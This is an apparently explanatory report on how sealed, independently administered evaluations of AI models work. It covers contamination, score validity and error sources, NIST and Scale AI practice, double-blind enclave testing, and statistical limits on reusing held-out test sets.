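# Independently administered sealed evaluations of AI models and their validity

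## What is a sealed evaluation, and what would make its score trustworthy?

A sealed evaluation is a test of an AI model on questions that the model's developer has never seen. Someone other than the developer runs the test, usually once, and the developer commits to the model and its settings before anyone reveals a question. It resembles a school exam, where candidates know the syllabus and the rules but not the questions. Most published scores for AI models come instead from benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks (called items) with a fixed scoring method. Researchers release a benchmark, and developers run their own models on it and report the results.

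SWE-bench Verified is a well-known public benchmark of this kind. In each of its 500 items, a model must change the code of an open-source software project to resolve a reported problem, and automated tests check whether the change works. According to R&D World (2026), a trade publication, Anthropic's own documentation reports a score of 95.0% for its model Claude Fable 5. A company considering buying access to the model, or a regulator deciding how far to trust it with important software, would want to know whether it would repair close to 95 in 100 faults in code that was new to it.

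Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, a report from a company that tests models independently, also gives 95.00%, so there is no sign here that the developer inflated its own score. The problem is the test items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Every leading model that OpenAI probed, all of them older than Fable 5, could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem statement for some items, evidently because those items were in its training data.

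OpenAI also had engineers review 138 items that one of its models did not reliably solve. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 items, which made those items extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Fable 5's 95% score on 500 items means about 475 passes, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. The score alone doesn't show whether it guessed correctly what the badly specified items required or remembered the original repairs.

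### Four properties that can come apart

Secret items, a frozen submission, a single sitting and an independent administrator are four separate properties of a test. People often call a test "private" or "independent" as if either word covered all four. Vals AI's run, for example, was independent, but its items were public.

Keeping test items secret protects against contamination, in which a model is exposed to the items, or close variants of them, before the test. It also stops a developer from preparing a model for that specific test. Secrecy is hard to maintain when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the tester must send every item to an endpoint, the online service through which outsiders query the model. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that each such call gives the provider a chance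 to log the item. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms let the company keep users' prompts for 30 days, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

A frozen submission is a model and its settings, which the developer commits to before anyone reveals a test item. Without the freeze, the developer could adjust the model once the questions were out, and keeping them secret until then would do little good. If the model runs behind an endpoint, the evaluator has to partly trust the developer to keep it frozen. Cruz and Aji (2026), who propose a sealed contest between language models in *LLM Olympiad*, concede that a commitment to one version would not reveal hidden routing or undisclosed tools on the developer's side.

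The single sitting addresses a problem that arises even if no item leaks. A developer who can retake the same test can use earlier scores to guide later submissions, which is called adaptive reuse. A developer can also enter many versions and publish only the best. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, providers tried up to 27 private variants before making one public, according to research that Cruz and Aji cite. Suppose 27 equally good versions take a test on which chance typically moves each score, independently, by 2 points up or down. The best score will on average be about 4 points above the versions' true level. Developers can still compare versions in-house before a sealed test, but that does less harm because the luck that helps a version win on other tests doesn't carry over to the sealed items.

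An independent administrator makes the remaining choices instead of the developer. These include how to set up the harness, the software that gives a model test items, tools and limits, and collects its answers. A developer who controls the harness can choose wording and time limits that suit its own model, and can withhold a bad result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside testers gain legitimacy from having no conflict of interest, including when choosing which risks to examine. But the institute thought the science was too new for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

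Evaluators also vary in how independent they are. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also supplies training data to developers, and Truong and colleagues worry that patterns from the test may turn up in the data its clients buy. A government body has less of this problem. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST set out a programme to test submitted models on unreleased data as a neutral third party (NIST, 2026).

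Familiar kinds of test combine these properties in different ways. In a shared task, organisers invite many teams to solve a problem but keep the correct answers, or labels, to themselves.

| Format | Secret items | Frozen submission | Single sitting | Independent administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified | No | No | No | Sometimes; developers often run it themselves |
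| Private benchmark, such as SEAL | Yes, unless they leak | Depends on the tester | Varies; the same items may serve for many models | Usually, though perhaps with commercial ties |
| Shared task with hidden labels | Labels secret; the type of task is public | Seldom | Varies | Organisers score; teams keep many choices of method |
| Sealed event | Yes, until scoring ends | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cruz and Aji had not run an event like the one in the bottom row when they proposed it, and their evidence is about the failings of the other formats. The table does not include the held-out test set, which is data that developers keep out of training and use to estimate performance on new cases. Such a set may be public and reused many times, so it need not have any of the four properties.

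### Construct, reliability and validity

A test with all four could still produce a misleading score, and psychologists who study testing have terms to describe how. The construct is the ability or tendency that a test is meant to measure. For a driving test, it is safe driving on ordinary roads. An examiner cannot observe all of that in half an hour, so they watch a sample of manoeuvres instead.

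Reliability is how far a score would repeat on a second measurement. A driving test is reliable if a learner who passes on Monday would also pass on Thursday with another examiner. Validity is how far the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a score. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park might be very reliable, and a pass would be decent evidence that someone can park. But it would be poor evidence that they can join a motorway, even if the layout of the car park were kept secret until the day.

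SWE-bench Verified contains a close parallel. The model never sees the automated tests used to judge its code. In one item, the task is to make a program use type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, when it draws diagrams. The tests require a function named "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the problem report. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but chose another name would fail every time. OpenAI found over-strict tests of this sort in 35.5% of the items it audited. If such an item were newly written and kept sealed, the model could not have seen it in training, but the test would still be faulty. The score might then be too low instead of too high, because remembering the original fix is one way a model can pass a faulty test.

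The mismatch can also affect a whole set of items even when no single item is faulty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mathematics competitions that forbid calculators. Their problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. New problems in the same style would have the same gap, even if they were sealed. Such gaps may well be common, since only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

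NIST's sealed evaluation programme began with three tasks. In the largest, models judge images of genetic variants over 10,000 trials, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. That is enough trials for a precise score on that task, but NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

### What goes into an observed score

An observed score mixes several things, and an informal sum keeps them apart:

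observed score = performance on the construct + luck in the choice of items + run-to-run chance + effect of settings + inflation from exposure or selection

Suppose a reported score of 90% breaks down as 82 + 2 − 1 + 3 + 4. The buyer wants to know the 82 but sees only the 90. These numbers are invented, and the sum is only a way to keep track of the components, because real components interact. For example, a given wording may help one model and hinder another. And if the test items don't measure the construct, the 82 is performance on something else.

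Generalizability theory is a formal framework related to this calculation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory concerns how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to other conditions that a researcher would accept just as readily. The most obvious example is a different set of items. NIST's *New Report* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Buyers nearly always care about generalized accuracy, and two models can differ clearly on the test questions while the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy remains weak.

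How much each source of error contributes depends on the test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) broke down the error in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, a measure of spread, while accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. On a safety benchmark in which other AI models judged the answers, 43.8% of the variance came from the choice of judges and another 16.7% from judges disagreeing about particular items. Adding items reduces the error that comes from which items happened to be selected, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient.

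Scores vary by chance from run to run because most models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of the stability of models' reasoning, attributes only 0.6% of the variation between individual results to repeats when it compares models, and 1.2% when it compares reasoning strategies. These percentages cover only shifts that raise or lower the results of a whole run. If one answer changes from right to wrong while another changes from wrong to right, that variation is included in the roughly one quarter that the analysis leaves unexplained.

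Settings can affect a score far more than any of this. Claude Fable 5 refused many biology questions, and Vals AI scored it in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% when a second model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The model, questions and tester were the same both times. The same choice affects the score of a later model: Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 85.02% or 79.03% on a test of command-line work, depending on how refusals are handled. Both ways of counting are valid, because the higher score describes the combined service a customer could set up and the lower one describes what the model will do alone.

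Sealing mainly reduces the last term of the sum, the 4 points of inflation in the invented example. It prevents developers from practicing on the exact items or picking the luckiest of many attempts, although a new item may still resemble something on the web. Sealing only partly addresses the effect of settings. Using the same harness for every model stops developers from choosing settings that favor their own, but the shared settings still affect scores and may affect some models more than others. Sealing does not change random variation between runs.

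A sealed score also still depends partly on which items happened to be chosen, and sealing can make this worse. Good secret items are expensive to write and lose their secrecy once published, so a sealed test may well have few of them. Cruz and Aji accept that a small set of tasks can produce rankings that reflect what the organisers happened to include. In the invented example, then, a sealed test would return 82 shifted by the luck of a new selection of items and by any effect of the new settings.

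### One sitting is not one answer per item

A single-run evaluation gives each model one scored sitting, with no feedback and no second submission. Within that sitting, the harness can ask the model every question five times, in separate conversations, and combine the answers. This still protects against adaptive reuse, because the developer learns nothing between attempts and cannot swap the model. Many researchers use "run" to mean each repeated call with identical input, so a single-run evaluation may contain several runs in their sense.

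Repeated answers to the same item make it possible to measure the noise in a score. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by a language model, uses three answers per item because noise cannot be calculated from one. But the organisers have to fix the number of answers, and the rule for combining them, before the sitting. If a model gets an item right 60% of the time, its average over many attempts will be close to 60%. Under a majority vote among five answers, it passes the item 68% of the time, and if one correct answer in five is enough, it passes 99% of the time. An organiser who chose between these rules after seeing the results would bring back the selection that the single sitting was meant to prevent.

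New questions reduce the error in a score more than repeats of the same questions do. In Messing's experiment with MMLU, a design that asked every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that used the same number of calls where they helped most, which at first meant on new questions. A sealed test may not be able to add questions, because its stock is fixed and often small. Once all the questions in Messing's experiment had been used, asking each one in several wordings still reduced the error. With larger numbers of calls, the error fell to about half that of a design with a single wording and one answer per question.

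## How is a sealed evaluation run, step by step?

Cruz and Aji's March 2026 proposal for an "LLM Olympiad" (LLM stands for large language model) describes the full procedure, from the call for questions to the release of the results. They took the idea from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers keep the problems confidential until the contest ends. The proposal includes no trial run, but it spells out choices that anyone running a sealed test has to make.

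### Public rules, secret tasks

The organisers start by publishing a syllabus. It sets the form of the inputs and outputs, the limits on length and time, the tools a model may use and how the organisers will combine scores. In Cruz and Aji's example, questions can be up to 12,000 characters long and answers up to 1,000, and the model gets 30 seconds for each item. A developer can check that its model works within those limits without learning anything about the questions.

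The syllabus leaves out the types of task, so developers would not know whether their models will have to pull facts out of incident reports, answer questions from supplied evidence or do something else. In a shared task, by contrast, a team can build a system that does the announced task and little else. The drawback of keeping task types secret is that organisers can't publish the exact scoring method for a task without hinting at what the task is. The example syllabus therefore specifies only an overall score in which every task counts equally, and organisers disclose the measure for each task after the evaluation.

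The questions come from an open call. Each proposal includes a problem statement, a scoring plan, the data source and a note on the mistakes the task should expose. A committee selects and edits proposals, checks them for overlap with existing text, and looks for ambiguities and loopholes in the scoring. Cruz and Aji think the simplest rule is to bar task authors from entering models in the same round, much as people who contribute Olympiad problems may not train contestants.

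Developers then freeze their submissions. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, the submission is a software package that the organisers run on their own machines. For a closed model, the developer names a version, promises not to change it during the evaluation and gives the organisers access to an endpoint. The organisers would report results for open-weight and closed models separately, because they fully control only the runs on their own machines.

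The suggested timetable allows four to six weeks for the call for tasks, four for choosing and sealing them, four to six for the call for submissions, and one or two for the evaluation, which adds up to three to four months. A first event would have five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 items each. At 30 seconds per item, a model answering 5,000 items one at a time would need at most about 42 hours.

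The organisers run every model through the same harness, which also logs settings and failures. Its rules on retries and randomness could easily decide a close result. The organisers might allow a single retry if a connection drops, but they have to say so beforehand, along with how they will score a timeout. To handle randomness, they can either fix the number of answers per item or require deterministic decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next piece of text. Deterministic decoding makes a result easier to repeat, but customers who use the model with random sampling will get something slightly different from what was tested.

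After scoring, the organisers publish the results, then release the tasks, scoring code and harness within two to four weeks. Cruz and Aji would call a first event a success only if, among other things, at least one independent group could use this material to reproduce some of the results or test a new model.

### What a published hash proves

To let outsiders confirm later that nobody changed the test, Cruz and Aji suggest encrypting the archive that holds the tasks and publishing its hash before the evaluation begins. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. Once the organisers release the archive, anyone can recompute its hash and compare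 it with the published one.

If the organisers secretly dropped a task after seeing that a sponsor's model had failed it, the archive they released would no longer match the hash they had published. The archive also contains the scoring code, so a change to the marking rules would be detectable too, even though the entrants had not known those rules in advance.

But a matching hash does not show that the test stayed secret. A committee member could send a developer the questions, or the archive and its key, and the hash would still match because copying a file doesn't change it. A matching hash also doesn't show that the questions were any good, or that the committee didn't choose them to suit a particular model. And a hash published after the scores came in would be no evidence against the dropped task in the example.

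The committee seals the questions before the call for submissions opens, so for four to six weeks they could leak while developers can still change their models. Only restricted access and conflict-of-interest rules protect the questions during that period. Organisers could instead freeze the models first and write the questions afterwards, but then the question writers would know which models had entered.

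### The paper's own list of threats

Cruz and Aji go through the event phase by phase, assuming that participants will push hard for a good score and exploit any ambiguity, and that organisers will make mistakes. While the committee prepares tasks, the risks are leaks and accidental overlap with material on the web. Screening can catch some duplicates, but a paraphrase of a new question may already be in a model's training data. They therefore describe a good result as stronger evidence than a public leaderboard gives, but not as proof that the material was absent from the model's training data.

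After developers freeze their submissions, the main worry is that a closed endpoint might still change, so the harness can include a few duplicate items as a check. In the paper's illustration, a model asked twice to convert 3/4 to a percentage answers 75% and then 0.75%. The organisers would record the inconsistency in a separate stability report. However, a model that samples its output randomly can contradict itself without any tampering, and an endpoint that passed every question to a stronger hidden model might answer both copies correctly. The check therefore detects instability, which may be unrelated to whether the developer kept the submission frozen.

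Running all the tests centrally adds a risk, because a bug in the shared harness can affect every team instead of just one. Cruz and Aji propose that organisers disclose any scoring bug, fix it and rerun all submissions. This is fair to open-weight models on the organisers' machines, because they can't have changed since the first run. A closed model is harder to rerun fairly, because its developer may have the questions from the first run in its logs, and only the promise not to change the model prevents the developer from using them.

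They also want separate people to set the rules, choose the tasks, run the harness and write the report, so that no one group controls the whole event. They concede that this is a heavy burden for a new event. It may also be hard to persuade good task authors to do the work and keep it secret for months without knowing whether the event will be worth it.

### NIST's tests on data it never releases

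NIST has tested face recognition software on sealed data for about two decades. Its 2006 Face Recognition Vendor Test used "sequestered" photographs, which NIST defines as data that researchers and developers had not seen before. Developers send in finished software. NIST supplies no training images and does not allow the software to adapt to photographs it receives during the test, because customers nearly always use such software without modifying it.

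In the 2018 test, according to the engineering magazine Machine Design, NIST used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people and kept all of them from the developers. The developers submitted compiled libraries, which are programs translated into machine instructions that are hard for a person to read. NIST ran them as black boxes behind a standard interface, so it could test them without seeing their source code or sharing its photographs.

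In Cruz and Aji's Olympiad, the organisers would publish the questions afterwards and need new ones the next time, whereas NIST keeps its data and goes on testing. NIST says participants in the main tracks of its current programme can submit new software as often as every four months. If the photographs stay the same, a developer could learn a little from each score, but only slowly, with at most three attempts a year.

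NIST's July 2026 programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, extends the approach to other kinds of AI. Outside data providers contribute the private datasets and the tasks. In its road map, NIST (2026) envisages hundreds of tasks eventually and promises to report each score with its uncertainty. The programme opens with the genetic task and two others. In one, models interpret data from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons) in 641 trials. In the other, they look for public safety emergencies in images in 3,000 trials.

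Only one model had results at launch, an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST lists as "Example Model 1". That was enough to test the evaluation process, but it doesn't yet show how models compare or whether the owners of the most valuable closed models will submit them. NIST says on its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page that it will protect submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

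### Scale AI's first-encounter rule

Scale AI has no copy of the closed models it tests, so it has to send its questions to their developers. When it launched its SEAL leaderboards in May 2024, with private questions on coding, mathematics, following instructions and several languages, it assumed that a developer might keep whatever it was sent. By default, Scale (2024) counts a model only if none of its developer's models has been given the prompts (the texts put to a model) before.

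The rule applies to the developer, not just the model, because the developer owns the logs. Suppose a company's model is tested in April. Its autumn model has not been tested on the prompts, but the company has had months to read them and could have trained the new model on them. Under the rule, the autumn model is not eligible until Scale writes new prompts.

A company that releases several models a year would use up prompts quickly. Scale said that it would refresh the leaderboards several times a year. For a major launch where it judges the risk to be low, it may also include a model whose developer has already had the prompts, but it greys out the model and adds a note about the risk. This seems a sensible compromise, though the most prominent models are the most likely to carry that note, and readers have to rely on Scale's judgement of how large the risk was.

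### Why querying an endpoint discloses the test

Scale's rule matters even though connections to an endpoint are normally encrypted, because that encryption only protects the question in transit. The developer's server has to decrypt the text before the model can process it, so the developer's systems then hold a readable copy. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that contracts and promises not to keep logs leave the evaluator trusting the developer. Even if the developer acts in good faith, a copy of the prompts can accidentally end up in a store of user data that another team later uses for training.

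Some test owners have therefore held questions back. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, because running the fully held-out version through OpenAI's endpoint would have risked exposing it. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its private test on Claude Fable 5 for the same reason.

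Bucknall and colleagues use sets to describe the general difficulty. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if these sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). Let P_E be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem is *mutual* if these sets overlap too (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). A sealed test of a closed model is a clear case. The evaluator would need the weights, which the owner guards, to keep its questions private, because the owner would need the questions to run the model for the evaluator.

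NIST avoids this problem in its face recognition tests because developers give it their software. Developers of leading language models very rarely do anything similar. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. The weights cost a great deal to produce, and anyone who stole them could use the model without paying and strip out its safeguards.

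### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test meant to keep both secrets at once. ("Double-blind" comes from medicine, where its meaning is slightly different.) The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, ran one evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other.

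| What went in | Who supplied it | Who was not supposed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Google DeepMind | AVERI and the Singapore institute |
| Prompts for AVERI's evaluation | MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium | Google |
| Prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context | Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Google |
| Software for submitting and approving code | OpenMined, a non-profit | Nobody; it is open source |
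| Computers | Google Cloud | Not applicable |

MLCommons drew its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, its safety benchmark. No model had ever processed them. The prompts were meant to elicit dangerous answers on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

Both the weights and the prompts went into a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Trask and colleagues explain that a customer normally has to trust a cloud company not to read the customer's data while processing it, and not to run a different program from the one requested and send back false results.

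An enclave protects the data by encrypting the machine's working memory. The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who physically removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data, because the key never leaves dedicated hardware.

Attestation lets participants detect the substituted program. It is a signed hardware report of which software is running in the enclave. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements that anyone can check against the manufacturer's published certificates. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The signed report lists these hashes, and a participant compares them with the ones it expects before sending anything. The participant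 also supplies a random number for the report to include, which proves that the report is fresh. The report contains a new encryption key made inside the enclave, so the participant knows that its data will go to that enclave and not to another machine.

These hashes have the same limitation as the Olympiad's. They identify the software but do not show that it is safe. The attestation would contain the correct hash even if the program copied every prompt to Google. To check that the software is safe, somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same hash.

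An enclave ordinarily protects one customer from the cloud company, but here two customers also needed protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires can agree on a short public program that takes both bank balances, outputs only who has more, and deletes everything. Each checks that the enclave is running that program and then sends in a balance. The two sides of an AI evaluation can't simply do the same, because the code they contribute may itself be a trade secret.

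The proposed solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, on the condition that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. Adding two arrays of numbers could be on the list, for example, while anything that sends data over a network could not. A program checks this automatically, so an evaluator could approve code it had not fully read and still know that the code had no means of sending its prompts out. The complete procedure has seven steps:

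1. The developer assembles the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator assembles the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only extra power this brings is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each side obtains the attestation.
4. If their code has to fit closely together, each side can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
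5. Each side uploads the real material, with the secret parts of its code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code once both have approved it, and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them.

In AVERI's evaluation, AVERI staff received the model's encrypted answers, decrypted them and graded them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own account, reports that AVERI did give Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work.

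Neither AVERI nor Google published a safety score for the model. The main finding of the technical report by Trask and colleagues is that the method could be made to work with a commercially valuable model and a real private benchmark. If the method becomes routine, it could ease the shortage of questions that Scale's rule creates, because prompts that the developer never sees stay secret after use. A developer that received detailed results every time could still learn from those results.

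### How much trust the pilot still required

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report, whose authors come from all five organisations, supports a weaker claim. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts, and replacing them with public ones would have been too large an engineering job. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code, and the automatic check could not cover all of it. Trask and colleagues say that AVERI knew this and accepted it. But the approved list was meant to let an evaluator trust code it couldn't read, and AVERI did not have that assurance for part of Google's code.

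The attestation also had gaps. Google publishes the expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, the source code is open, and outsiders have validated its build process, but they cannot reproduce an individual build because each one uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues recommend a design in which every participant does its own verification without relying on a central service.

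The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read a customer's data, and that they have little reason to. In the pilot, however, the cloud company was Google, which belonged to the same group as the developer, the one party the prompts had to be kept from. Unlike a neutral cloud company, Google might have some use for a set of safety prompts.

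None of this suggests that Google looked. How much the gaps matter depends on what an evaluator is worried about. The pilot was a large improvement on querying an endpoint for preventing accidents, such as prompts passing from an ordinary log into next year's training data, because the prompts never passed through the normal service and its logs. It offered weaker protection against a developer determined to cheat, who could try to hide something in the code that nobody else had inspected. Accidents are probably the more common problem, but evaluators would have to plan for cheating as well if a lot of money or a legal penalty depended on the result.

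An earlier rehearsal shows that a neutral host is possible. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that ran on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia provided the attestation services, so neither the developer nor the evaluator controlled the machine. However, the trial used only public material. GPT-2, a small language model that had long been public, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential data. A developer might be much less willing to load a valuable model onto another company's computers.

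Hardware can also fail. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that researchers have broken earlier secure chips by inducing faults in them or by picking up information that leaked indirectly as they ran. They fairly present these attacks as part of how the technology matured, but prompts stolen through a flaw in the chip can't be made secret again.

The pilot's model was an easy case. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the model was at least thirteen months old when the partners announced the pilot. Google has since released newer Flash-Lite models, including the one described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. The pilot's model was also the cheapest in its family, as MINT Research notes, and it fitted on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The largest models need many processors. Trask and colleagues name enclaves spread over many machines as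 their next step, and the report on the 2024 trial warns that the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about the model.

People's time is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The technical report, citing Nvidia, puts the slowdown from using an enclave at under 5%. In the 2024 rehearsal, the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including preparation and approval, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The rehearsal used a public model and five questions. Trask and colleagues found that when both sides had real secrets, the slowest parts were the legal agreements and the review of each other's code.

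## What does sealing add to an ordinary held-out test set?

Setting some examples aside before training takes almost no effort, and the first score on such a held-out set is already an unbiased estimate of how the model will do on new cases from the same source. Sealing a test takes months of work or special hardware, and it can only add to that score a guarantee that it really is the first. The value of this guarantee depends on what goes wrong when people reuse a test set.

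A model's score may be too high or too low because a particular set of questions happens to suit it or not. If nobody built or chose the model with those questions in mind, these errors average out to zero, which makes the score an unbiased estimate. The precise condition, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) state in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, is that the model must be independent of the held-out data.

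A single score can still be some way off. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far. If a test has n items, each worth between 0 and 1 point, then

chance that the score is off by more than ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 items, there is at least a 95% chance that the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the truth.

Testing more models weakens this guarantee only slowly, as long as developers fix all the models in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) multiplies the right-hand side by k, the number of models, because each model adds another chance of a large error. The worst error then grows roughly as √(log k / n). On the same 1,000 items, the margin rises from 4.3 points for one model to 7.3 points for 1,000 models.

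### How earlier scores spoil later ones

If developers use one score to decide what to submit next, the later models are no longer independent of the test, even if nobody has seen the answers. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack on a contest that publishes its questions but keeps the yes-or-no answers secret. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer among those lists for each question. Each of those lists is slightly more accurate than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages into a higher score.

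On a test of 4,000 questions, the best of the random lists would typically score between 52% and 53%. The majority list, the only one of the 1,001 submissions to use earlier scores, would score about 61%, although it would do no better than a coin toss on any other questions. Its excess over 50% grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the excess by about ten. If developers had fixed all the submissions in advance, the same increase would multiply the margin for error by only about 1.4.

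People can do something similar without meaning to. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each described by 10,000 random variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, though its true accuracy was 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the same held-out set to choose the variables and to test the classifier.

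A company that submits a language model to a private benchmark usually cannot submit a list of answers, so it would learn less from each score. But it can still build on whichever version does best.

### Rationing the feedback

One remedy is to keep using the test set but reveal less each time. Dwork and colleagues' "reusable holdout" puts an algorithm, called Thresholdout, between the analyst and the held-out data. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on the training set. If its held-out accuracy is close to that (within about 4 points in their experiment), the algorithm returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If the held-out accuracy is 70%, the algorithm returns 70% plus a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

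In a repeat of the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. It still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the variables had a real connection to the label. But the method needs a training set from the same source as the held-out set, and a general-purpose language model trained on a large part of the web has no obvious equivalent of that training set.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, does not need a training set. It shows an entrant a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 80%, submissions that score 79.1% and 80.4% would both return "80%", while one that scores 81.3% would return "81%". A score can improve by a full point at most 100 times, so the feedback contains little information however many models people submit. Entrants who respond to it can therefore reach only a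 limited number of different models, and the formula for models fixed in advance can cover all of these at once. The error grows at most roughly as the cube root of (log k)/n.

This guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard, and other submissions don't get accurate scores. Blum and Hardt also tested the method on 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and the rankings were almost the same as the official ones.

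Later work found several weaknesses in this protection. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), an entrant with many accounts can also weaken the protection, and the number of test items needed to prevent this grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The most relevant problem for language models may be that leaderboards now often report many scores for each model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the protection weakens when a model can be "the best so far" in many senses. Attacks on four language-model benchmarks confirmed the vulnerability, but it is unclear how often it affects ordinary development.

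A sealed test that each model takes only once is the strictest form of rationing, because the score cannot influence a later submission. But organisers can then test only one version of each model, whereas the Ladder can handle thousands of submissions on one set of items. Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout helps if the answers are already in a model's training data.

### The best of many attempts

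Choosing the highest-scoring version can inflate the reported score even if nobody learns anything from earlier results. In the earlier example, the best of 27 equally good versions scored about 4 points too high on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average excess is the standard error of each score (2 points) multiplied by the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, where k is the number of versions. For 27 versions, that maximum is about 2.0.

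| Versions tested | Average excess, independent errors | Average excess, errors with correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

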